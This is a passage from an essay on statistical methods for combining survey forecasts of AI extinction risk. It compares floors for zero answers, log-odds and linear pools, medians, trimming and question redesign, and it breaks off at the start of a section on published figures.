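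One rough way to choose the floor is to assume that the zeros come from rounding. Satopää's forecasters gave probabilities to two decimal places, so 1% was the next answer above zero. Someone who rounds to the nearest whole percentage writes 0% for any credence below 0.5%, so 1% is too high as a guess at what they meant. The middle of that range is 0.25%, and with that floor the log-odds pool of the five answers is 5.2%. This only works if rounding explains the zeros, because 0.25% is also too high for a respondent who meant one in a billion or exactly zero.

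The floor has to apply to every answer below it, including exact zeros. Otherwise, with a floor of 1%, an answer of 0% would be raised to 1% while an answer of 0.1% would stay at 0.1%.

The order of averaging and bounding also matters. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) averages the probabilities of AI forecasters first, then raises any result below 5% to 5% and lowers any result above 95% to 95%. This order is harmless with a linear pool. With a log-odds pool, a single answer of 0% would make the pooled forecast 0%, and the bound would then raise it to 5%, whether the other respondents had said 1% or 90%.

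Another repair is winsorizing, which moves the most extreme answers in to a chosen percentile of the group's answers. Sevilla has suggested the 5th and 95th percentiles for people who worry about outliers. The method fails if too many people answer 0%. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, counted the zeros in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 participants. On human extinction from AI by 2100, 7 of 163 forecasters (4.3%) answered exactly 0%, so the 5th percentile is above zero and winsorizing stops those answers from forcing the pooled forecast to 0%. On extinction from nuclear war, 10 of 161 (6.2%) answered 0%, so the 5th percentile is itself 0% and the log-odds pool stays at 0%. If two of those ten had answered above 0%, the pooled forecast would also have been above 0%.

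The institute's own software package, *Utilities for Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts* (2024), avoids this by replacing each 0% with a percentile of the non-zero answers. The default is the 5th percentile, and setting the percentile to zero uses the smallest non-zero answer instead. For the five answers, the default replaces 0% with 1.6% and gives a pooled forecast of 7.4%. Using the smallest non-zero answer, 1%, gives 6.8%.

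When the other respondents agree with each other, this repair can oddly give a sceptic more influence for saying 1% than for saying 0%. Suppose that four people say 20% and a fifth says 0%. All the non-zero answers are 20%, so the repair replaces the 0% with 20%, and the pooled forecast is also 20%. If the fifth person had said 1%, the pooled forecast would have been 11.6%.

Giving less weight to people who answer 0% doesn't work alone, because the combined forecast is still 0% if they have any positive weight, but it helps in combination with a floor. With a floor of one in a million, cutting the weight of the person who said 0% from one fifth to one tenth raises the combined forecast for the five answers from 1.1% to 3.6%. The other four people have to take up the lost weight, because a pool whose weights add up to less than 1 responds too weakly to new evidence. *Composite Bayesian inference*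 (2015) notes that log-linear pools (another name for logarithmic pools) are externally Bayesian when the weights add up to 1, and that the converse holds for a broad class of rules.

### How far the floor moves the result

A short calculation shows how much the choice of floor matters. Let z be the share of respondents who answered 0%, f the floor, and M the average log odds of everyone else. The pooled log odds are

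L = (1 − z) × M + z × ln(f/(1 − f)).

When f is small, f/(1 − f) is almost equal to f, so lowering the floor tenfold subtracts z × ln 10 from L. This **multiplies the pooled odds by 10^(−z)**.

In the running example, one person in five answered 0%, so z is 0.2 and each tenfold cut in the floor multiplies the pooled odds by about 0.63.

| Floor | Log-odds pool of the five answers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6.8% |
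| 0.1% | 4.4% |
| 0.01% | 2.8% |
| One in a million | 1.1% |
| No floor | 0% |

The multiplier doesn't depend on the other respondents' answers, so a researcher can work out how sensitive the pooled odds will be just by counting the zeros.

| Share who answered 0% | Odds multiplier, floor cut from 1% to 0.1% | Odds multiplier, floor cut from 1% to one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.91 |
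| 4.3% | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.01 |

If some people also answered 100%, and the ceiling is as far below 100% as the floor is above 0%, the two groups offset each other, and only the difference between their shares affects the average. With the sixth answer of 100%, the example has one answer at each extreme, so they cancel out. The pooled forecast is then 19.5% for any floor up to 1%, whereas without a floor it was undefined.

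A fixed floor also weakens external Bayesianity, the property that made the log-odds pool attractive. Suppose the five respondents learn something that is ten times more likely if a catastrophe is coming. Updating the pooled 6.8% directly gives 42%. If the researcher surveys them again instead, the person who said 0% still says 0%, the researcher enters 1% again, and the pool is 31%. The pooled odds rise by a factor of 10^(1 − z), or about 6.3, instead of 10, where z is the share of respondents who said 0%.

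Critics can fairly object that the result then depends on the floor the researcher chooses. The 6.8% and the 1.1% come from the same five people's answers, and they differ sixfold only because the researcher changed the floor. If half the respondents to a survey answered 0%, choosing a floor of one in a million instead of 1% would divide the pooled odds by 100, though either floor would look reasonable in a footnote.

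Defenders can reply that most groups of careful forecasters contain few zeros. If 4.3% of answers are zero, as Grilo found for AI extinction, cutting the floor tenfold lowers the pooled odds by about 9%, which is small compared with the disagreements among forecasters. Satopää and colleagues also reported that their results were insensitive to the exact replacement values, provided the replacements kept extreme answers from becoming highly influential. A floor of one in a million may not meet that condition.

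The reply is convincing only when the share of zeros is small. The rule implies that a tenfold cut in the floor changes the pooled odds by less than 10% only if that share is below about 4.6%. The AI extinction question in the tournament just meets this condition, and the nuclear question doesn't. The share should also include positive answers below the floor, since the floor replaces those too. With a floor of one in a million, an answer of one in a billion has exactly the same effect on the pool as a 0%.

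## The view that medians should be used or extreme answers discarded

A researcher who doesn't want to choose a floor can instead take the median, *trim* the answers (remove the same number from the top and the bottom before averaging), or delete only the answers of exactly 0% and 100%. People often confuse these methods, but they give very different figures for the five answers in the running example.

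| Answers kept | Median | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five (0%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 60%) | 5% | 17.2% | 0% |
| One trimmed from each end (1%, 5%, 20%) | 5% | 8.7% | 4.9% |
| Only the 0% deleted (1%, 5%, 20%, 60%) | 12.5% | 21.5% | 10.6% |

Trimming halves the linear pool, while deleting the 0% raises it by a quarter.

### The middle answer

The median is the middle answer when you put the answers in order, or the midpoint of the middle two if there is an even number of answers. It doesn't depend on how extreme the extreme answers are. The median of the five answers is 5% whether the lowest is 0%, one in a billion or 4%. That is attractive if you doubt that people can tell a risk of one in a million from one in a billion, but trust them to say whether a risk is above or below 5%.

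Suppose seven people give answers from 10% down to one in ten million, each a tenth of the one before. The linear pool (the mean of their answers) is 1.59%, which is 159 times the median of 0.01%. Averaging log odds would give a figure that high only if you discarded the four or five lowest answers, and ignoring most of the group is hard to justify.

Real AI forecasts can be spread even more widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, answers on human extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0% to about 92%. The organisers' headline figures were medians: 0.38% for superforecasters (generalists with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 3% for AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that taking medians improved on individual participants' accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. That is a good reason to combine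 forecasts, but it doesn't show that the median is the best method. In Simon M's test on Metaculus questions, the median scored worse than the log-odds pool but better than the linear pool.

On a yes-or-no question with an odd number of respondents, the median is also externally Bayesian, meaning that updating every forecast and then taking the median gives the same result as updating the median itself. Suppose the median is 5% and everyone learns something that is ten times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. The person who said 5% moves to 34%, and because the respondents stay in the same order, 34% is the new median. Someone who said 0% stays at 0%, which would break this property in a log-odds pool with a floor but doesn't break it for the median.

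Medians work badly when a question has several possible outcomes, because they may not add up to 100%. In the earlier example of three experts who each favour a different period for the arrival of transformative AI, the median for each period is 25%, so the total is 75%. If each expert instead rules out a different period and thinks the other two equally likely, the median for each period is 50% and the total is 150%.

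A median can also fail to reflect the views of a well-informed minority. If 51 of 100 respondents say 0% and 49 say 30%, the median is 0%, even if the 49 have all seen evidence that the others haven't. Medians can also be very unstable when a group splits into two camps, although people usually choose them for their stability. If two people in this example switch from 0% to 30%, the median jumps from 0% to 30%, while the linear pool rises only from 14.7% to 15.3%.

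### Trimming both ends

Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with strong track records, removed the highest and lowest of 11 answers to each question about AI risk and averaged the log odds of the other nine. This gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came before AI was advanced enough.

The answers to that question ran from 3% to 91.5%. Because none was 0% or 100%, trimming made little difference: the group's figure was 25%, and it would have been about 27% with the two removed answers included. The rule is more useful as protection against a single answer of 0% or 100%. If the lowest forecaster had said 0% instead of 3%, the trimmed figure would still have been 25%, but the untrimmed log-odds pool would have been 0%. If two forecasters had said 0%, one of those answers would have remained after trimming and made the pool 0%.

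Samotsvety had used the same rule six months earlier in a forecast of nuclear war, giving "the extremity of outliers" as the reason. In its nuclear forecasts, seven forecasters' estimates of the chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London in October 2022 ranged from 1% to one in 100 million. The log-odds pool of all seven is 0.02%, and dropping the highest and lowest raises it to 0.07%. The median is 0.1% and the linear pool is 0.2%.

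Trimming removes equally from both ends, but it usually still shifts the combined forecast. In the running example, the 60% is much further from the other answers than the 0% is, so trimming lowers the linear pool. On the log-odds scale, the 0% is infinitely far from the other answers, so the same trimming raises the log-odds pool.

The best-known research on trimming is more about calibration than outliers. Linear pools tend to become underconfident as forecasters disagree more, so *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl, 2014) proposes removing forecasts from both ends, which makes the pooled forecast narrower. When forecasters are overconfident and mostly agree, the paper proposes removing forecasts from the middle instead.

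They tested both on the US and European Surveys of Professional Forecasters, in which economists give probabilities for different ranges of future inflation or growth. In one version of the method, the researcher takes each possible value in turn, such as 2% inflation, and trims the highest and lowest probabilities that inflation will be below it, which is the same as trimming the answers to a yes-or-no question. Trimmed pools could beat the linear pool. Taylor and Taylor (2020) explain in *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* that removing the ends helped with inflation, where the forecasts were underconfident, and removing the middle helped with growth, where they were overconfident.

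So this research doesn't support discarding extreme answers in general. Removing the middle answer from the running example raises the linear pool from 17.2% to about 20%, and removing the middle three leaves only the 0% and the 60%, which average 30%. A researcher can't tell which end of this range is better without knowing whether the group is overconfident or underconfident, and nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to check that against.

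*Ensembles of Overfit and Overconfident Forecasts*, a later paper from the same line of research, gives a reason to prefer trimming to the median. It models forecasters who are overconfident and have also read too much into their data. In this model, averaging the forecasts gives ranges that contain the outcome too often, and taking the median gives ranges that contain it too rarely. A trimmed average falls in between.

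Taylor and Taylor compared ways of combining forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the United States, which 36 teams submitted in 2020. In the 22 states with fewer than 1,000 deaths, the median's 95% ranges scored 52% better than those of the simple average, and heavily trimmed averages did almost as well. But for the national total and the four hardest-hit states, the median scored 14.5% worse than the simple average. Five series are not much evidence, but they were the ones with the most deaths. Trimming may also help less with probabilities. A forecast of deaths has no upper limit, so one extreme forecast can move an average far, whereas one answer among 100 can move a linear pool of probabilities by at most a percentage point.

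### Deleting only the zeros

People who delete zeros rely on the claim that respondents who give them aren't taking the question seriously. Jaime Sevilla made this claim on 1 October 2023, in the discussion under Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023). One of the winning essays, by Alex Bates (who also writes as Froolow), had averaged the log odds of survey answers about AI risk. Ted Sanders, another entrant, objected that a single answer of 0% would have reduced the whole model's result to 0%. Sevilla replied that if anyone gives something a 0% chance, "you can safely assume they are not taking the situation seriously and ignore them".

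Sevilla also pointed out that the linear pool has the opposite weakness, since one high answer can keep it high. This is a fair reply to people who think only log odds have trouble with outliers, but it doesn't show that people who answer 0% are careless.

The claim is partly right, since an exact zero on AI extinction breaks Cromwell's rule. But some careful respondents answer 0% because they round down, and others mean exactly zero and have a reason for it. One participant in the tournament recalled a teammate who said that humanity couldn't go extinct unless God decided to end the world. Most forecasters would reject that premise, but holding it isn't a sign of carelessness. Six of the seven people who answered 0% on AI extinction in the tournament were superforecasters.

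Inconsistent answers are better evidence than extreme ones that someone isn't taking a survey seriously. Another participant remembered forecasters who thought an event more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and one who estimated that fewer than 100 future humans would ever live. A researcher could remove careless respondents without favouring either side by deleting all the answers of anyone who makes such mistakes, whatever probability they gave for AI risk.

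Deleting only zeros favours one side, because it can never lower the result. If k of n people say 0%, deleting their answers multiplies the linear pool by n/(n − k). If half of a group says 0% and the other half says 10%, deletion doubles the linear pool from 5% to 10%. The new figure describes only the people who think a catastrophe is possible, rather than everyone the researcher surveyed. Deleting answers of 100% as well can balance this, but only if there are some. Nobody in the tournament gave 100% for AI extinction, so deletion there could only raise the figure.

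Removing extreme forecasts from only one end can be reasonable when past outcomes support it. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) combines 90 methods of forecasting large losses on the FTSE 100, an index of British shares. One of its techniques removes only the lowest forecasts and another only the highest, but past results determine how many to remove. For the lowest forecasts, the best number to remove was close to zero. AI risk researchers who delete only the zeros have no such results on which to base that choice.

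Deleting answers of exactly 0% also leaves in answers that are almost zero. Grilo excluded predictions of exactly 0 from the tournament data as "nonsensical", but kept a prediction of about 1 in 100 billion for AI extinction and another of about 1 in a trillion for nuclear extinction. The first lowers the log-odds pool for AI extinction by about 12%, even though it is one of 156 answers.

In a small group the effect is much larger. If the lowest of the five answers in the running example were one in a trillion, the log-odds pool would be 0.07%. If that person then lowered their answer to 0%, the researcher would delete it and the pool would rise to 10.6%, almost 150 times as high. The median would also rise, from 5% to 12.5%. It is hard to defend a rule that lets a sceptic raise the group's figure by lowering their own answer. The obvious fix is to treat all answers below some small number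 alike, but then the researcher has to choose that number, which is as arbitrary as choosing a floor.

### What to do with "never"

Surveys about timelines raise the same problem when respondents can answer "never". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 of 170 people, most of them AI researchers or participants in AI conferences. The survey asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. For each of three probabilities, respondents either chose the year, from 2012 to 5000, by which they thought such machines would exist with that probability, or ticked "never". The published medians and means leave out the "never" answers. The last column below shows the mean with each "never" counted as the year 5000.

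| Probability | Answered "never" | Median year | Mean year | Mean year with "never" as 5000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 2022 | 2036 | 2071 |
| 50% | 7 | 2040 | 2081 | 2201 |
| 90% | 28 | 2075 | 2183 | 2647 |

Any date a researcher substitutes for "never" is as arbitrary as a floor, and seven people out of 170 are enough to move the mean for the 50% question by 120 years. Taking a median doesn't require a substitute date, because "never" can count as later than every year. On the 90% question, including the 28 people who answered "never" would move the median from the middle of the dates given to about 60% of the way through them. The median would still be a year, though probably later than the published 2075.

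Those 28 people should not be dismissed as unserious. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that such machines will ever exist has to tick "never" on the 90% question, because their probability never reaches 90%. Only two people ticked "never" on the 10% question, so at least 26 of the 28 thought the chance would reach 10% at some point.

Müller and Bostrom also published results from AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where participants who answered "never" meant it literally. Of 123 participants, 50 said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 said it would take more than 50 years. Deleting the "never" answers raises the share who expected it within 50 years from 19% to 32%. The median answer is "more than 50 years" with or without them, but if 12 other participants had answered "never", the median of all the answers would have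 been "never".

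## The view that the question should be changed so that fewer people answer 0% or 100%

Floors, medians and deletion all deal with extreme answers after people have given them. Supporters of the fourth view would rather ask a better question, because a 0% can mean several different things and the number alone doesn't show which. Small changes to the question look useful. The best-known large change lowered the public's estimate of AI extinction risk about 600,000-fold, but nobody knows whether the new answers were better than the old ones.

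### What a 0% can mean

An answer of 0% may simply be the result of rounding. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), the economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari proposed using all of a person's answers to estimate how coarsely they round, and then treating each answer as a range. If someone's other answers are all multiples of 10, their 0% could mean anything up to 5%. If they answered 0.03% to another question, their 0% probably means less than 0.005%. In the running example (0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%), replacing the 0% with the middle of its range gives a log-odds pool of 8.0% if the person rounds coarsely and 2.1% if they round finely.

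Discomfort with small numbers can't explain every zero, though, because superforecasters gave most of the exact zeros on each of the four extinction questions Grilo examined from the tournament.

Some people answer 0% because the event seems impossible as defined. "Extinction" means that nobody survives, and a respondent may think that AI could kill billions of people but that some islanders or submarine crews would survive. Others may expect a disaster, but only after the deadline in the question. 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with an economist who helped run the tournament, describes a later study that shows how much the deadline matters. People sceptical about AI risk in this century still gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, or a disaster on the scale of losing half the population, within 1,000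 years, while people worried about AI gave 40%.

Someone who thinks the whole subject is science fiction, or free advertising for AI companies, may also answer 0% in protest.

Then there are people who make the mistake that Ord saw in scientists' calculations, and report what an argument implies as if it couldn't be wrong. Let m be the probability that the argument implies, q the chance that the argument is mistaken, and r the probability the person would give if it were. Their credence should be

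(1 − q) × m + q × r.

If an argument implies that the risk is 0%, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is mistaken and the risk is actually 5%, it supports an answer of 0.05%. That figure comes entirely from the chance that the argument is mistaken. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom making the same point, that for unlikely but very harmful events, uncertainty about the assessment often matters more than the assessment itself.

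A few people really are certain, such as the forecaster in the tournament who thought that only God could end humanity. They will still answer 0% on a better form, and the form shouldn't be designed to change that answer.

### What a 100% can mean

Most of these explanations also apply, in reverse, to an answer of 100%. Someone may round up from 99.7%, or may be sure that transformative AI will arrive eventually and overlook the date in the question. Some high answers may also be the equivalent of the protest vote, since Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment to the cause in the AI safety community.

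A respondent can also be certain of a conditional claim and answer as though its condition had already been met. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book about superintelligent AI *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A reader who fully accepted that claim might answer 100% when asked about extinction, even while thinking there is a 30% chance that governments will stop anyone from building it. Their answer should be at most 70%. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, removed most of this ambiguity by telling respondents to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded".

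Reporting the probability an argument implies, without allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong, is as much a mistake for answers of 100% as for answers of 0%. If an argument implies certain catastrophe but has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 20% if it were wrong, the formula gives 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 20% = 92%. That is still alarming, but it doesn't force a log-odds pool to 100%, as an answer of 100% would.

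The wording of a question may encourage people to answer 0% or 100%. *Variants of uncertainty influence extremity of probability judgments* distinguishes events that people treat as simply true or false from events that they treat as having some tendency to happen, and hypothesizes that this difference affects how extreme their judgments are. "Can a machine want power?" sounds as if it has a fixed answer that an expert ought to know, so it may get more answers of 0% or 100% than a question about how things might turn out.

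### Asking a second time

When a 0% is ambiguous, researchers can ask the person what they meant. In *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance*, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011) tried a version of this with H1N1 influenza (swine flu). Health researchers want to know whether people who report a 0% risk feel invulnerable, and so may need better information, or are only rounding. The study asked participants how likely they were to catch the virus and to die if they caught it, and allowed more precise answers between 0% and 1%. Bruine de Bruin and her colleagues concluded that this two-step procedure measured feelings of invulnerability more precisely and more validly.

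Changing the question appeals to researchers who want to pool log odds because it lets respondents choose their own floors. If the person who said 0% in the running example answers 0.01% when asked again, the log-odds pool is 2.8%, the same as with a floor of 0.01%, but it now depends on the respondent's judgment instead of the researcher's.

Answers that are still 0% on a second try need a floor, but there should be fewer of them, so the choice of floor matters less. If half of the forecasters who said 0% on AI extinction in the tournament had given a positive number when asked again, lowering the floor tenfold would have reduced the pooled odds by about 5% instead of 9%.

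Putting the second question only to people who said 0% would be unfair, because their answers can only go up. Someone who wrote 1% to avoid writing zero may have meant one in a million, and people near 100% should have the same chance to be precise. The procedure may work less well for AI than for swine flu, because human extinction is a far less familiar danger.

Another option is to enlarge the bottom of the scale. Some health surveys use a "magnifier scale", which shows the range from 0% to 1% as if through a magnifying glass. *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale* (Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues, 2005) tested whether it lowers people's answers for unlikely events without lowering them for likely ones. Health researchers wanted the scale to lower answers they considered too high. If researchers use it for AI risk to separate real zeros from small numbers,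 it may therefore also lower some answers of 2% or 3%, because respondents may take the large space below 1% as a sign that sensible people answer there.

A coarse scale also gets rid of zeros, but only by grouping them with other low answers. Kestin and Soares, who surveyed the audience at a talk about AI risk, offered seven ranges, from "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)" to "Above 95% (near certain)". To calculate averages, they counted these two as 2.5% and 97.5%. This in effect sets a floor and a ceiling, and it replaces an answer of one in a million with one 25,000 times as high. Wide ranges are quick to fill in, which suits an audience answering on their phones, but they don't distinguish someone who thinks extinction is impossible from someone who gives it a 4% chance.

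The psychologist Barbara Mellers told the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum that geopolitical forecasts are less accurate when the scale has too few categories, and that the best forecasters lose the most accuracy. Jeffrey Friedman, who worked with her on the research, added that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events such as mass atrocities. This is good evidence that some people can use small probabilities meaningfully, though it comes from skilled forecasters and from kinds of events that have happened before.

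### From 2% to one in 30 million

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. They first answered in percentages, and their median answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. For human extinction from any cause by 2100, the median was 5% for the public, 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts.

The institute then surveyed the same group again using a different form. It began with about ten examples of events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". 80,000 Hours reports that the median answers fell sharply.

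| Event by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as "1 in X", after examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The same group of people gave estimates of a 2% chance of extinction and a one in 30 million chance. In a world of 8 billion people, the first amounts to 160 million expected deaths and the second to about 270. A government could reasonably make AI safety a top priority based on the first estimate and ignore the subject based on the second.

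The result is also evidence that a robust pooling method will not solve the problem. These figures are already medians, and the change came from the middle of the group, so trimming, winsorizing or choosing a careful floor would not have prevented it.

The ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes barely changed. It was 40% in the percentage version and 50% in the other. A ratio of medians need not match the ratio between any one person's answers, but the small change suggests that people had a fairly steady view of how AI compares with other threats to humanity, and very little idea of how large any of those threats was.

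### Which answer should anyone believe?

The smaller numbers are arguably closer to what people think. Karger believes that people who give a low percentage often don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000. Most percentages people see in daily life describe fairly ordinary events, such as rain or an election result, so 2% may be their way of writing "very unlikely". Karger mentions an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI. When a journalist asked whether that meant a 0% chance of extinction, she answered "Not zero" and suggested about 15%.

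Research on ordinary dangers suggests the same thing. Yudkowsky (2008) describes a 1978 experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues in which people severely overestimated how often rare causes of death occur and severely underestimated common ones. If AI extinction is a rare event, answers in percentages are probably too high. But this argument can't show that they are, because the survey is meant to find out whether AI extinction is rare.

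Answers in percentages also vary from one survey to the next. In earlier work on extinction from AI by 2100, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that the most common answer in the United States was about 1%, but the median was about 15%, several times the 2% in the institute's survey.

The argument against the smaller numbers is that the form may have produced them. People saw a list that included several very unlikely events before giving a number, and people tend to stay close to numbers they have just seen. When Karger's team repeated the exercise without the least likely examples, several participants chose the lowest number left on the list. Karger thought they might be badly calibrated, or might only have meant that the risk was very low. If they only meant that it was very low, they were ranking AI extinction below everything else on the list, and the researchers' choice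 of examples determined the number. The list then works like a floor that the researchers may not realise they have set.

The "1 in X" format may have an effect of its own. Denes-Raj and colleagues ran three experiments on people's tendency to judge a 1-in-20 chance less likely than an equal 10-in-200 chance. In other experiments on unlikely hazards, people's estimates depended strongly on whether they filled in "1 in X" or "X in 100,000", even when they could compare the hazard with other risks. Because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, its survey can't show how much each contributed. A cleaner test would give some people the same examples in percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and others the "1 in X" format with only common events, such as rolling a five on a die.

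The experiment also doesn't show how experts would respond to the new form. Karger said that the institute had not tried it on superforecasters or AI specialists, who may well have firmer views and more practice with probabilities. But even if the new form reduced the AI experts' median by a factor only one thousandth as large as the public's, that median would still fall from 3% to one in 20,000.

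### Testing a form on risks with known answers

Researchers can't test a question format by checking extinction forecasts against outcomes, but they can test it on rare events that have reliable statistics. Karger demonstrated this by asking his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, which was much closer to the correct figure of about one in 50,000. The comparison raised her estimate, so examples of rare events don't always push people towards tiny numbers.

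One interviewer's guess is very little evidence, and Karger didn't claim otherwise. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute listed better ways to ask about low probabilities among five topics for future research. Pavel Atanasov, a forecasting researcher, later led a large experiment on the subject. After collecting forecasts from a few hundred people, the team was finding that some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others, but Karger warned that the pattern might not last and that they didn't yet know what worked well.

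Even a clear result for lightning may not apply to AI, because last year's lightning deaths are a good guide to this year's, while extinction has no such record. Karger suggests moving away from familiar statistics gradually, for example by asking about the chance of dying from lightning in 50 years' time, when today's statistics will be less relevant. That seems a sensible way to find out how quickly a form's accuracy declines as the statistics become less useful, but it can't test the form on an event that has no statistics at all.

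### Cut-offs, steps, ranges and reasons

Researchers can also avoid asking for a tiny probability. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes fixing the probability and letting forecasters choose the outcome. Instead of asking how likely AI is to kill everyone, a researcher might ask what number of deaths from AI has only a 1% chance of being exceeded, and what number has only a 0.1% chance. A person who would have written 0% for extinction might answer "a million" to the first question and "50 million" to the second, which is far more informative than a zero. Respondents still have to understand what 0.1% means, though. Some may also avoid giving a number at all. When Müller and Bostrom's survey fixed the probability and asked for a year, some people answered "never" instead of 0%.

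Karger and colleagues also suggest dividing an unlikely event into steps. An extinction scenario might require AI to become powerful enough, escape human control, acquire weapons, defeat attempts to stop it and then kill every survivor. Someone who gives each step a 10% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gives the whole scenario a 1 in 100,000 chance without writing any number below 10%.

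The result, however, depends on how the researcher divides up the event. Ten steps at 50% each give about 0.1%, and the researcher can easily halve that figure by adding another plausible-sounding step. Listing separate routes to extinction can raise the result instead, because people often give the parts of an outcome a higher total probability than they give the outcome itself. Karger and colleagues proposed that future tournaments train forecasters to notice this inconsistency and let them practise on probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, but their paper had not tested these methods on extinction questions.

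Asking for a range would help people whose belief isn't a single number. Somebody might think the chance of an AI catastrophe is anywhere between one in a million and 10%, and write 0% because that seems closest to the lower end. The range shows how unsure that person is, but a researcher who needs one figure must still reduce it to a point. The midpoint is 5% on the probability scale and about 0.03% on the log-odds scale, so summarizing one person's range raises the same disagreement as choosing between the linear pool and the log-odds pool to combine several people's forecasts.

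Asking forecasters for their reasons is probably the most useful addition to the question, because reasons help to show which kind of zero a researcher has. Narayanan and Kapoor found that some of the tournament's forecasters worried less because AI might look for resources in space instead of on Earth. If someone answers 0% because of this argument, the researcher can ask how sure they are of it. Reasons also show when a forecaster has taken a number from someone else. Karger saw experts base their forecasts on Toby Ord's book about existential risk, and a superforecaster replied that this was only one philosopher's opinion. A researcher can manage to read a paragraph from each of 160 forecasters, but reading one from each of several thousand survey respondents takes much longer, and many respondents would leave the box empty.

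### People who refuse to give a number

Some people object to putting a probability on AI extinction in any format. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against using such numbers in public policy because there are no comparable past events and no reliable theory from which to estimate them. They say the industrial revolution, for example, is no guide to whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine. By contrast, insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and scientists can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact from physics and thousands of smaller impacts.

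They don't think a forecaster's good record on other subjects is enough reason to trust their forecast of AI risk. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it. They say experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They don't object to forecasting AI risk as an academic activity, and they support forecasts of nearer, more measurable things, such as AI's effect on jobs.

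Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the evidence seems largely right, and the "1 in X" experiment supports it, but governments may still need probabilities. Karger points out that people who make decisions about a risk already rely on unstated forecasts, and writing them down at least lets others disagree. A reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident, as Narayanan and Kapoor are, that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary.

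People who distrust these numbers may still have a rough idea of what counts as low. Narayanan and Kapoor say Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist, which implies a threshold near 0.015%. They don't offer this as their own estimate, but it suggests that some people who stay out of surveys would have lowered the results.

Dropping such people from a linear pool means assuming their average answer would have matched everyone else's. The table shows what this assumption can hide in a survey of 100 people where 80 answer 10% and 20 refuse to answer.

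| What the 20 would have answered | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.015% | 8.0% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 18% | 14.7% |

Real samples are unlikely to be neutral. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that many forecasters belong to communities that already worry about extinction. About 180 people attended the talk that Kestin and Soares studied, and 89 completed both surveys. Their median before the talk was in the 40–60% range, while AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. Karger calls the tournament's experts a convenience sample of people willing to spend months on the subject. He doubts that dropouts affected the overall figures much, because few participants changed their minds, but this reasoning doesn't apply to people who never signed up.

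Someone who means "I refuse to answer" may enter 0% if the form requires a number, and will be missing from the data if they can leave it blank. A box for "I don't think anyone can put a number on this" would avoid both problems, and publishing how many people ticked it would let readers work out how much the refusals could change the combined forecast. With 20 refusals out of 100, the linear pool in the example must lie between 8% and 28%, whatever those 20 people believe, but the log-odds pool could be anything from 0% to 100%.

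## How much the choice changes published AI risk figures

In published data on AI extinction and catastrophe, the choice of average usually affects the result more than the choice of floor does. But in surveys about timelines, so many people answer 0% or 100% that a log-odds pool depends almost entirely on the floor.

### The tournament

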